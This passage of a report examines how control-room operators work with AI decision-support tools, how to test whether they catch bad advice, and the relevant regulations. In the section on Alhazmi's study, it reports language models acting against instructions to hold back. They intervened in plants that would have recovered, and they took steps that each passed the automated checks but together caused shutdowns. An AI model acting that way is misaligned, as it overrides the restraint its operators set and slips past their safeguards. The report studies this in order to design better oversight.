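The groups rated their own situation awareness about the same, but when researchers questioned them during the scenarios, people with suggestions scored significantly lower. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that awareness increased, which contradicts their results section. The lower scores call for some caution because the questions differed. Group 3 had to say which alarm to check first, while group 4 had to say what the AI system was about, and was sometimes asked as early as the second minute instead of the sixth.

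When the system gave suggestions, people looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. They kept their eyes on one point for longer, made smaller and slower eye movements, and had narrower pupils. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign of more focused and less demanding work. It could also mean that people had stopped scanning the rest of the plant, and their lower awareness scores support this explanation.

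The third scenario was harder for everyone. The group with suggestions became less accurate during the alarm flood and reported a higher workload. The recommended cooling temperature kept moving up and down, so anyone following it exactly had to keep making adjustments while other alarms went off.

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios...*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that observers saw several people miss a new suggestion at first, and many forget to click the button that acknowledged it. Some used the suggestions only when they realised that they had no time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought that the two disagreed, and gave up on the AI. In the third scenario, the supervisor told everyone to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but nobody managed to. Context may have little effect when too much arrives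 at once, even if it comes from a person with authority.

The simplest aid was alarm color. People in group 1, whose alarms were all white, took longer to react and opened more displays than they needed because they couldn't tell which alarm was critical. Putting the procedures on a screen instead of paper made no significant difference to how helpful people found them.

### What students can show about operators

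An experiment with students can reveal faults in a design. One participant who wanted to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button because both buttons were blue. A licensed operator could make the same mistake. Operators would probably also find it hard to follow two sources of guidance at once, since the difficulty comes from having too much to read.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. An experienced operator may recognise a nitrogen fault from the trend line and gain little from a suggestion, or may notice sooner that a suggestion is wrong. Real crews also share the work. Amazu and colleagues list the lack of working operators and the use of a single simulated plant among their study's limitations.

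The design also leaves out the central problem of context sharing. The researchers had built the recommender for these three scenarios and treated its advice as the best available, so nobody had to detect bad advice. Participants also received nothing like the call about line B, so they had no information that the software lacked. The experiments therefore can't show whether people under pressure would take three minutes to enter such information.

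### Language models in abnormal situations

Work on language models in 2026 has concentrated on what the software can do and has hardly tested it with people. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) let models supervise the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that is unstable without control. The models could act without asking anybody, but only from a fixed list. They could change nine targets within limits, switch on ready-made control functions, start one of four approved procedures, do nothing or shut down the plant. They had no direct access to the valves. A program checked each action against fixed limits and, for most kinds of action, also simulated the next six hours.

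Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each with four language-model set-ups, which used three models between them. The plant shut down in 3 of these 156 runs, compared with 15 of 39 runs under conventional control with some functions switched off. But there were no shutdowns in 39 runs under conventional control with all functions on, and none with a simple nine-rule program. The plant also produced more under full conventional control.

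The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the plant would have recovered by itself, although their instructions called for restraint and they had an exact forecast. One of these interventions shut the plant down. In this and the two other shutdowns, the models took several steps that each passed the checks but together upset the liquid levels over many hours.

The study had no human participants and provides little evidence about emergencies that last minutes. Every decision took effect after a fixed delay of three minutes, whatever the model's actual response time. In the one case that Alhazmi traces in detail, the plant without help took about four hours to reach its pressure limit. That gave the main model time to revise its diagnosis. Its first diagnosis was right in only 10 of 39 runs, and its last in 26. An operator with fifteen minutes may get only the first diagnosis.

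At first, the models received the target and measured values for product quality as separate numbers. In one scenario, the main model took no action in any of three runs while the product stayed far off target. When the summary also gave the difference between the numbers, the model corrected the problem every time.

NuHF-Claw identifies an event from plant data, finds the matching procedure and traces the clicks it requires. It then simulates how long the operator would need and where they might get confused, while a language model estimates the risk of human error. If the risk is high, the software can only suggest an action, and the operator has to approve it. The risk estimate takes up to 150 seconds. Adding that to the thirteen-minute budget for line A would bring the total to 15.5 minutes, which is over the limit.

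Xiao and colleagues tested the software on a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor with three graduate students, although the paper later refers to six participants. The students carried out shutdown procedures and were rewarded for speed. The predicted times closely matched those recorded from their mouse movements. The paper claims that the software supports safer decisions, but this is still a design goal because the study didn't compare people who had the software's advice with people who didn't.

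### One plan or several

None of these experiments compared one recommendation with several under time pressure. One seems better, since an operator with four minutes to read can't weigh five strategies. In a 2012 nuclear experiment that Abbas and colleagues describe, software that helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedure cut both errors and decision time by 25%. But a single plan can also mislead, as it misled the pilots who accepted a computed route between two storms.

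Preparation removes much of this conflict. The operator can compare several plans in the afternoon, choose one for each likely fault and note what would rule it out. During the emergency, the screen shows that plan with its main assumption, such as "Line B out; neighbouring substation can take 40 MW", and lets the operator open one alternative with a click. It should also show which step in the written procedure the plan replaces, so that the operator doesn't have to work out whether the two are compatible.

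Prepared plans also go out of date, so the quick search in Koster and colleagues' real-time pattern should include checking manual entries. If no prepared plan fits, the assistant should report this immediately so the operator has time to improvise.

### When to interrupt and when to stay silent

Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding suggestions until operators ask for them, so that operators rely on their own judgement first. They base this on their observations and didn't test hidden suggestions. The approach is reasonable when there is time, but in the fifteen-minute case, an operator who doesn't know that a remedy exists may ask too late.

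The time budget gives a more definite rule for when to interrupt. Reading and switching take ten minutes without preparation, so advice on line A has to be on the screen by minute 5. With a prepared plan they take six minutes, and the deadline moves to minute 9. Before the deadline, the assistant should interrupt if its message would change what the operator does next. After it, a plan that needs ten minutes would only distract the operator, so the assistant should offer something quicker or nothing. By the same rule, the assistant should interrupt to ask whether line B is out, because the answer changes the plan and the operator can give it with one click. A question about the reason for the repair can wait until the next day.

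An assistant should also stay silent when the plant will recover by itself, or when the operator is already carrying out a sound plan. Alhazmi's results suggest that telling the assistant to hold back isn't enough. He proposes a fixed rule that blocks any action while the forecast stays within limits. But in a small trial, a cautious version of such a rule left the model in control only about 40% of the time, and an operator would have had to cover the rest. A silent assistant also has to show that it is still running, which FirstEnergy's alarm software failed to do in 2003.

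### When fixed protection should act alone

Sometimes no division of work between operator and assistant is fast enough. If line A could bear its overload for only five minutes, even the prepared plan, which takes a median of eight minutes, would succeed about one time in twenty. Such cases need a fixed protection system, which acts on a simple measured limit without input from the operator or the assistant. Alhazmi's plant also had one, which stopped the process at a set pressure regardless of what the language model was doing.

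Fixed protection needs almost no shared context. A relay on line A responds to the current in the line, so it works even if the network model still shows B in service. But it protects the line by disconnecting it, which blacks out the whole town. Engineers can add a gentler automatic step, such as cutting off 40 MW of customers who have agreed to it, but they have to choose the amount and the customers beforehand. If a repair or a new connection changes the grid, somebody has to check that the choice still works.

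Tasks that need constant small corrections also suit an automatic controller better than a person following advice. Controlling the cooling temperature in the third chemical-plant scenario was one such task. The operator could approve the controller's limits once and then use the remaining minutes for the telephone and the alarms that need a decision.

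## Testing the pairing before and during use

Suppose a crew rehearses the fifteen-minute overload in a simulator and relieves line A with two minutes to spare. The assistant may still have had the wrong status for line B, and the operator may have ignored its advice, or followed it and been lucky. To find out whether the two shared the context, a tester has to record the information each had at the time as well as the outcome.

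### Freezing the simulation

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The tester stops the simulator at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions at each of Endsley's three levels. For the two lines, the questions could be "What is line A carrying?", "Would the town keep its supply if line A failed?" and "What will line A carry at 18:00?" The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record.

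SAGAT's main strength is that it doesn't depend on operators' ratings of their own awareness. But it interrupts the work, and it penalises an operator who has forgotten a number but could find it in two seconds. Operators also learn from the questions what to watch for before the next freeze. A variant leaves the screens on and times each answer, which gives credit for knowing where to look but adds a task during the emergency.

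The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids interruptions by having operators rate their own awareness afterwards. This is easy to administer, but an operator who never heard about the outage has no reason to give a low rating.

### Comparing the operator's answers with the assistant's data

SAGAT compares the operator's understanding of the plant with its actual state. A test of shared context needs two more columns, one for the data the assistant used in its calculation and one for what the operator thinks those data are. The table shows the two-line case frozen at 10:40, before anyone has entered the outage. In this version, the neighbouring substation has lost some of its spare capacity, but the operator is unaware of the loss and the assistant's data don't include it.

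| Item | Simulator | Operator | Assistant | Operator's belief about the assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line B's status | Out | Out | In service | Out | Not shared, and the operator is unaware of it |
| Crew's finishing time | 16:00 | 16:00 | No entry | No entry | Not shared, but the operator can allow for it |
| Demand at 18:00 | 470 MW | 470 MW | 470 MW | 470 MW | Shared and correct |
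| Line A's limit | 450 MW | 450 MW | 450 MW | Not sure | Both have it, but the operator can't count on that |
| Spare capacity at the substation | 20 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW | Shared and wrong |

A single percentage would hide the differences between these rows. The first needs a warning or a quicker way to enter outages. The fourth needs only a clearer display. The last needs a check against a source outside the control room, because the operator and the assistant both have the same wrong figure.

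The assistant's column has to come from the data used in the calculation, not from a language model's answers about that data. Many suppliers may not give access to this data, so a buyer should ask for it in the contract.

A question such as "Does the assistant know about the outage?" reveals that there is an outage, and a person who guesses will be right half the time. A better question is "What status does the assistant have for each of these six lines, and since when?" This four-way comparison follows from the definition of shared context, but it lacks SAGAT's long record of use, so a control room should try it before relying on the scores.

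### Questionnaires, body signals and results

Most evaluations also measure workload and usability. On the NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. On the System Usability Scale, they rate how much they agree with ten statements, such as that the tool is needlessly complex, and their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. Both questionnaires take a few minutes and are useful for comparing versions of a screen, but neither can detect a wrong input, because a tool that calculates with the wrong line status is just as easy to use.

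Body signals don't depend on what people choose to report. For example, the time between heartbeats usually varies less as mental load rises. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes two simulator studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one arrangement the automation acted only with the participant's consent, and in the other it acted unless the participant objected. Heart, brain and other recordings showed effects of automation and task type that the participants' ratings sometimes missed. More automation did not consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios it made people feel more rushed.

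Signals such as heart rate show how hard an operator is working but not what they are working on. An operator puzzling over line B's status may have the same heart rate as one struggling with a badly designed menu.

Task performance is the measure managers care about most. It covers how long the operator took, which limits the plant exceeded and how much equipment the operator had to switch. Because a grid problem usually has several acceptable solutions, the tester has to decide beforehand how to score them. Performance can also be good when the process was bad, as in the rehearsal above.

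### What TenneT's operators thought of GridOptions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions in TenneT's control room with all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators. Each operator went through 11 small tasks with a researcher and answered a questionnaire about trust in AI. Four completed every task without trouble. Two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task.

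Three of the eight participants then did a few broader tasks in their own way in a second session. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first session, to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the results. They also chose one who had done less well.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
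| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected way of working | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The results are good evidence that the operators can navigate the tool. The usability score is weaker evidence because it comes from only three people, two of whom were among the best performers. The workload score of zero is also hard to interpret because the tasks may have been too easy to strain the operators, and no later version of the tool can improve on it.

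The last two rows come from a new method. The researchers used the Joint Control Framework, which places each perception, decision and action on a timeline, to set out the expected use of the tool in 20 steps. They compared these steps with recordings and found only one deviation: operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew which switches to operate.

High consistency is welcome if the tool is right, but three people who all follow the expected path may all miss the same error if it is wrong. The test could not show whether they would, because, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, none of the situations included a poor suggestion. They also note that stress or a higher workload might change the results, and propose testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with bad advice.

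A tester could begin with steps 3 and 4 of their 20, where the operator chooses the day and version of the data. This is the only choice that determines what all the later screens show. The tester could put an outdated version there and see whether anyone notices.

### One engineer and the ACAT recommender

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested a less mature tool more intensively. The tool, ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool), uses a neural network to recommend actions when losing one piece of equipment would overload others or push voltages out of range. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, set up a replica control room with a standard test network and seven scenarios of varying difficulty.

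After a day of training, the participant worked through every scenario both with and without ACAT, but never repeated one on the same day. A chest harness recorded his heartbeat and the software logged every switching action. After each trial he filled in questionnaires on workload and trust and gave a short interview.

The evaluation in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) had only one participant, partly because of the pandemic. The paper describes him as a power-system research engineer with a doctorate and experience of control-room operation at several utilities. He had never worked with the test network before.

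The measures disagreed in instructive ways:

- *Heartbeat.* In three of the six scenarios with enough data, both kinds of heart measure pointed to a higher load with ACAT. One scenario showed the reverse.
- *Workload questionnaire.* On average there was very little difference.
- *Time.* He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, one of which he solved from memory. The difference was not statistically significant.
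- *Trust.* In five scenarios he rated ACAT at about 2 out of 5 and the written procedures at just over 3.

Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT objectively helped the operator in a scenario about a lost transformer, because he needed less drastic action with it. The penalty they assigned for switching and generation changes fell from 369 to 201 in his trial runs of the solution. But the penalty was 285 when he repeated the scenario without ACAT, so practice may account for part of the gain.

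The similar performance in the two conditions is also weak evidence of the quality of the advice, because he often ignored it. The interview was more useful than the statistics. ACAT identified equipment by number, while operators use substation names, so translating its advice took him longer than solving the problem himself would have. It also kept recommending that he cut off customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. The last-resort rule was part of the context, and ACAT didn't have it. Testing with one experienced person was enough to find this fault, but not to show how often other operators would follow such advice.

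In the study, the participant worked out a complete solution in the practice window but then left out a step on the main console, confident that the rest would be enough, and some limits remained broken. Tests should continue until the operator has carried out the plan, because context can get lost between the decision and the switching.

### Planting faults

The direct way to find out whether operators catch bad advice is to give them some, in a simulator. Four faults cover most of the problems in the two-line case:

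| Fault | How to plant it | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | At 16:00, the assistant still uses the 08:00 demand forecast, although a newer one is on another screen | Notice the age and ask for a new calculation |
| Wrong line status | A "repair crew" phones to take line B out; the assistant's model keeps it in service | Correct the status before using any advice about line A |
| Missing constraint | A "field engineer" phones to say that nobody may switch at the neighbouring substation before 17:00; the assistant recommends switching there at 16:30 | Hold back the advice, enter the constraint and ask for another plan |
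| Sound advice that looks odd | All data are correct, and the assistant proposes an unfamiliar arrangement that works better than the usual one | Check it, then accept it |

The test needs the fourth case, even though it is not really a fault, because an operator who rejects everything would get full marks on the first three. For the same reason, each faulty scenario needs a matching version in which the data are right, and the tester should report both how often operators refuse good advice and how often they catch bad advice.

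The information that exposes the fault has to reach the operator during the scenario, or the result depends on luck. A former operator can try each scenario first to check this. The tester should also record separately whether the operator noticed that something was wrong, found the cause and acted in time. An operator who refuses the advice because "it feels off" has avoided the error, but the wrong status remains in the model for the next calculation.

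People who expect faults look for them, and the students in Griffiths and colleagues' study had reason to expect them because they met a failure about every fifteen minutes. An operator's response to the first unannounced fault is therefore the closest to real conditions, and it can be measured only once per operator. Operators should know that the simulator sessions may include faulty advice, but not when. They also need a promise that managers won't use individual results against them, because operators who fear the test will soon tell the next shift about it.

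### What eight out of eight proves

Suppose all eight GridOptions users caught a planted fault. The observed detection rate is 100%, but eight trials can't rule out a much lower true rate. If operators detect such a fault with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them catch it is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

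p = 0.05^(1/n)

If operators catch all eight faults in a test, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on their detection rate is 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.69. They could therefore still miss nearly a third of such faults.

| Faults caught | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 7 of 8 | 53% |
| 8 of 8 | 69% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

These eight people are the tool's only users, so the uncertainty is about what they would do on another night with a similar fault.

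Comparing two displays is even harder. Suppose all eight operators with a new display catch the fault, and five of eight others with the old display do. Even if the displays made no difference, all three misses would fall in the old-display group by chance 10% of the time.

TenneT can't recruit 29 users because its tool has only eight. Testing each user on four faults would produce 32 results, but they would not be independent, because someone who misses one stale forecast may well miss the next, and everybody is more alert after the first fault. It would be better for several control rooms with similar tools to use the same scenarios and pool their results, or for a utility to include one fault in each year's regular simulator training. The NRC's SACADA database already collects data on licensed operators' performance in training scenarios.

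Engineers can use software to test the assistant without operators. They can plant thousands of wrong statuses and old forecasts overnight and count how often the assistant raises a warning. Operators then need to be tested only on the cases the assistant missed and a sample of those it flagged.

### Who should take the test

Working operators are scarce, so researchers often test students instead. The NRC set up its Human Performance Test Facility partly to find out when this is acceptable. *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three of the facility's experiments, in which students did simplified nuclear control-room tasks on simplified screens. These tasks were meant to strain students about as much as the full tasks strain experts. The students and experts did experience comparable demands, and the paper concludes that students can help identify safety concerns related to workload.

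The NRC then repeated the work with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. According to Watkins and colleagues, one difficulty was comparing runs, because operators can reach a good result in many ways. A former operator on the research team therefore played the senior operator in every crew and kept the scenarios on a similar course. This made the runs easier to compare, but it also left the crews less free to make mistakes than a real crew would be.

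Students may lack operators' knowledge even when both groups show comparable strain. Tests with students can reveal faults in a screen, but not whether an operator would remember that a certain substation is awkward to switch in wet weather. Simplified tasks may also leave out the facts that the assistant lacks.

Students should ideally test the screens first to find the crude faults, then former operators should debug the scenarios, and finally current operators should take the tests that determine whether the assistant enters service. The current operators should include average performers and people at the end of a night shift. Preferably, none of them should have helped design the assistant, since anyone who did would know its weak points.

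### Predicting awareness from a model

Frequent freezes are impractical in training and impossible in a live control room, so some researchers want to estimate situation awareness from other data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, began with 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants. Five experts rated how much 11 factors, including training, stress, teamwork and interface quality, contributed to each event. The researchers built these factors into a Bayesian network that updates its estimates of an operator's stress and attention from skin conductance and pupil size. A separate neural network predicts the SART rating.

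Forty-one people, 33 of them licensed operators, took part in a test of the models using one 25-minute scenario about a ruptured steam generator tube. The estimated probability of adequate awareness fell from 0.778 to 0.762 and stayed within about 2% of the SAGAT scores. The neural network's predictions of overall SART ratings were off by about 14%.

The close match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The SAGAT scores barely changed, from 0.791 to 0.778, so a constant guess of 0.77 would have been slightly closer on average than the model. Chen and colleagues also call the model's estimates statistically equivalent to the SART ratings because a test found no significant difference. With so few data points, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and proving equivalence requires a different kind of test.

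The model also does not cover the content of an operator's awareness. It might indicate that an operator is overloaded, but not that he or she has forgotten line B. At present, it is probably most useful for planning tests. When the researchers assumed that awareness had failed, poor training and high stress became the most likely contributors. This is a reason to plant some faults during an alarm flood and with the least experienced crew.

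### Recording what each side knew

Tests before use can't cover every situation, so control-room staff also have to learn from ordinary shifts. After a bad decision, an investigator needs to reconstruct what information the assistant had and what the operator saw. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities couldn't do this for their AI systems.

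For each recommendation, the log should keep:

- the version of the software and the network model
- the measurements, forecasts and manual entries it used, with their ages
- the recommendation and any warnings as they appeared on the screen
- what the operator did with it, and when
- the operator's entries and the times of telephone calls around that moment

Such a log would let an engineer rerun the 10:35 calculation with line B out of service and check whether the missing entry affected the advice. A stored explanation from a language model cannot replace the inputs.

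No log can record what an operator had in mind, but the calls and entries are a fair guide to it, and a short interview on the same day adds more than one a month later. Storing a full network model with every recommendation takes a lot of space, which can be reduced by storing only the changes since the last saved copy.

### Reviewing overrides and acceptances

An operator who rejects advice can record the reason with one click: the assistant lacked information, the advice broke a rule, the operator preferred another solution, or there was no time. The first reason is the most useful because each case points to an item missing from the context inventory.

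Counting overrides can mislead, however. Take the hypothetical assistant that was wrong in 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and suppose its operators catch 90% of the wrong ones and refuse 10% of the right ones:

| | Operator rejects | Operator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Right advice (950) | 95 | 855 |

The operators prevented nine out of ten errors, but 95 of their 140 rejections were unnecessary. A manager who looked only at the rejections might tell operators to stop interfering. Whether the unnecessary rejections were worth it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

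The five most serious cases are among the 860 acceptances, none of which drew a complaint. A random sample of 50 acceptances would miss all five about three times in four, so the reviewers should look first at advice that operators accepted soon after a call from a field crew, or that relied on an old manual entry. A falling override rate may mean that the assistant has improved or that people have stopped checking its advice.

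### Retesting after changes and keeping skills

A test result applies to one version of the assistant on one version of the plant. ACAT, for instance, had learned from a single network with a fixed layout, so a new line would have put it outside its training. The pairing should also be retested after new sensors, revised procedures or software updates.

Engineers can keep every planted fault, and every real one from the logs, as a standard set and test the software on it after each change. If the warnings or recommendations differ, a few operators should repeat the affected scenarios in the simulator. A change in how the screen marks manual entries also calls for a simulator test, though a change of typeface doesn't. The utility also needs to keep the previous version ready in case the new one does worse.

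Operators' skills need checking too. If the assistant always prepares the evening security check, the operators may no longer be able to do it alone. They could do it by hand on one quiet evening a month and compare the result with the assistant's. This takes time and may produce a slightly worse plan that day, but it provides independent judgements for measuring how much the operators' errors overlap with the assistant's. Simulator training should include scenarios in which the assistant stops and, more importantly, scenarios in which it keeps running on bad data.

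### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission's concerns include invented output, configuration errors and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

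New York utilities must report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked the state's regulator for a similar review (Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*).

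An inventory is a necessary start, because nobody can test an assistant that management doesn't know about. But a utility could answer all these questions without finding out whether its operators would notice a wrong line status. In a later round, the commission could ask utilities what percentage of such errors their operators noticed, and in how many trials.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its proposals, and stop it safely. Under Article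 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

The rule covers only some control-room assistants. The Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but are not needed for it to function. Software that warns of a dangerous pressure probably qualifies, while a search tool for manuals probably doesn't. An optimiser that suggests how to relieve an overloaded line is a less clear case, and its owner needs legal advice. The Act sets no minimum detection rate. A planted-fault test would be good evidence that operators can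 detect anomalies and resist automation bias, and stronger evidence than a written policy telling them to do so.

NRC staff use NUREG-0711, the main guide for US nuclear plants, to review how an applicant has dealt with human factors. It covers everything from deciding which tasks to automate to monitoring performance after start-up. Before a new control room enters service, the applicant should test the complete system with trained crews in a realistic simulator. The scenarios should include equipment failures as well as normal operation, and the applicant should set the pass criteria beforehand. The measures include plant behaviour, task performance, situation awareness and workload.

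NUREG-0711 also advises against choosing participants who belong to the design team, took part in earlier evaluations or come from the best crews. By that standard, the second GridOptions session and the ACAT study would count as useful development work but not as final validation, which neither was meant to be. The guide predates language-model assistants and doesn't specifically cover what operators think the assistant knows, but a tester could ask them about this at each freeze.

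*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the broadest current advice for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published it in December 2025. It advises owners to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely. It warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it stops working, and it advises against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and leaves owners to design the tests.
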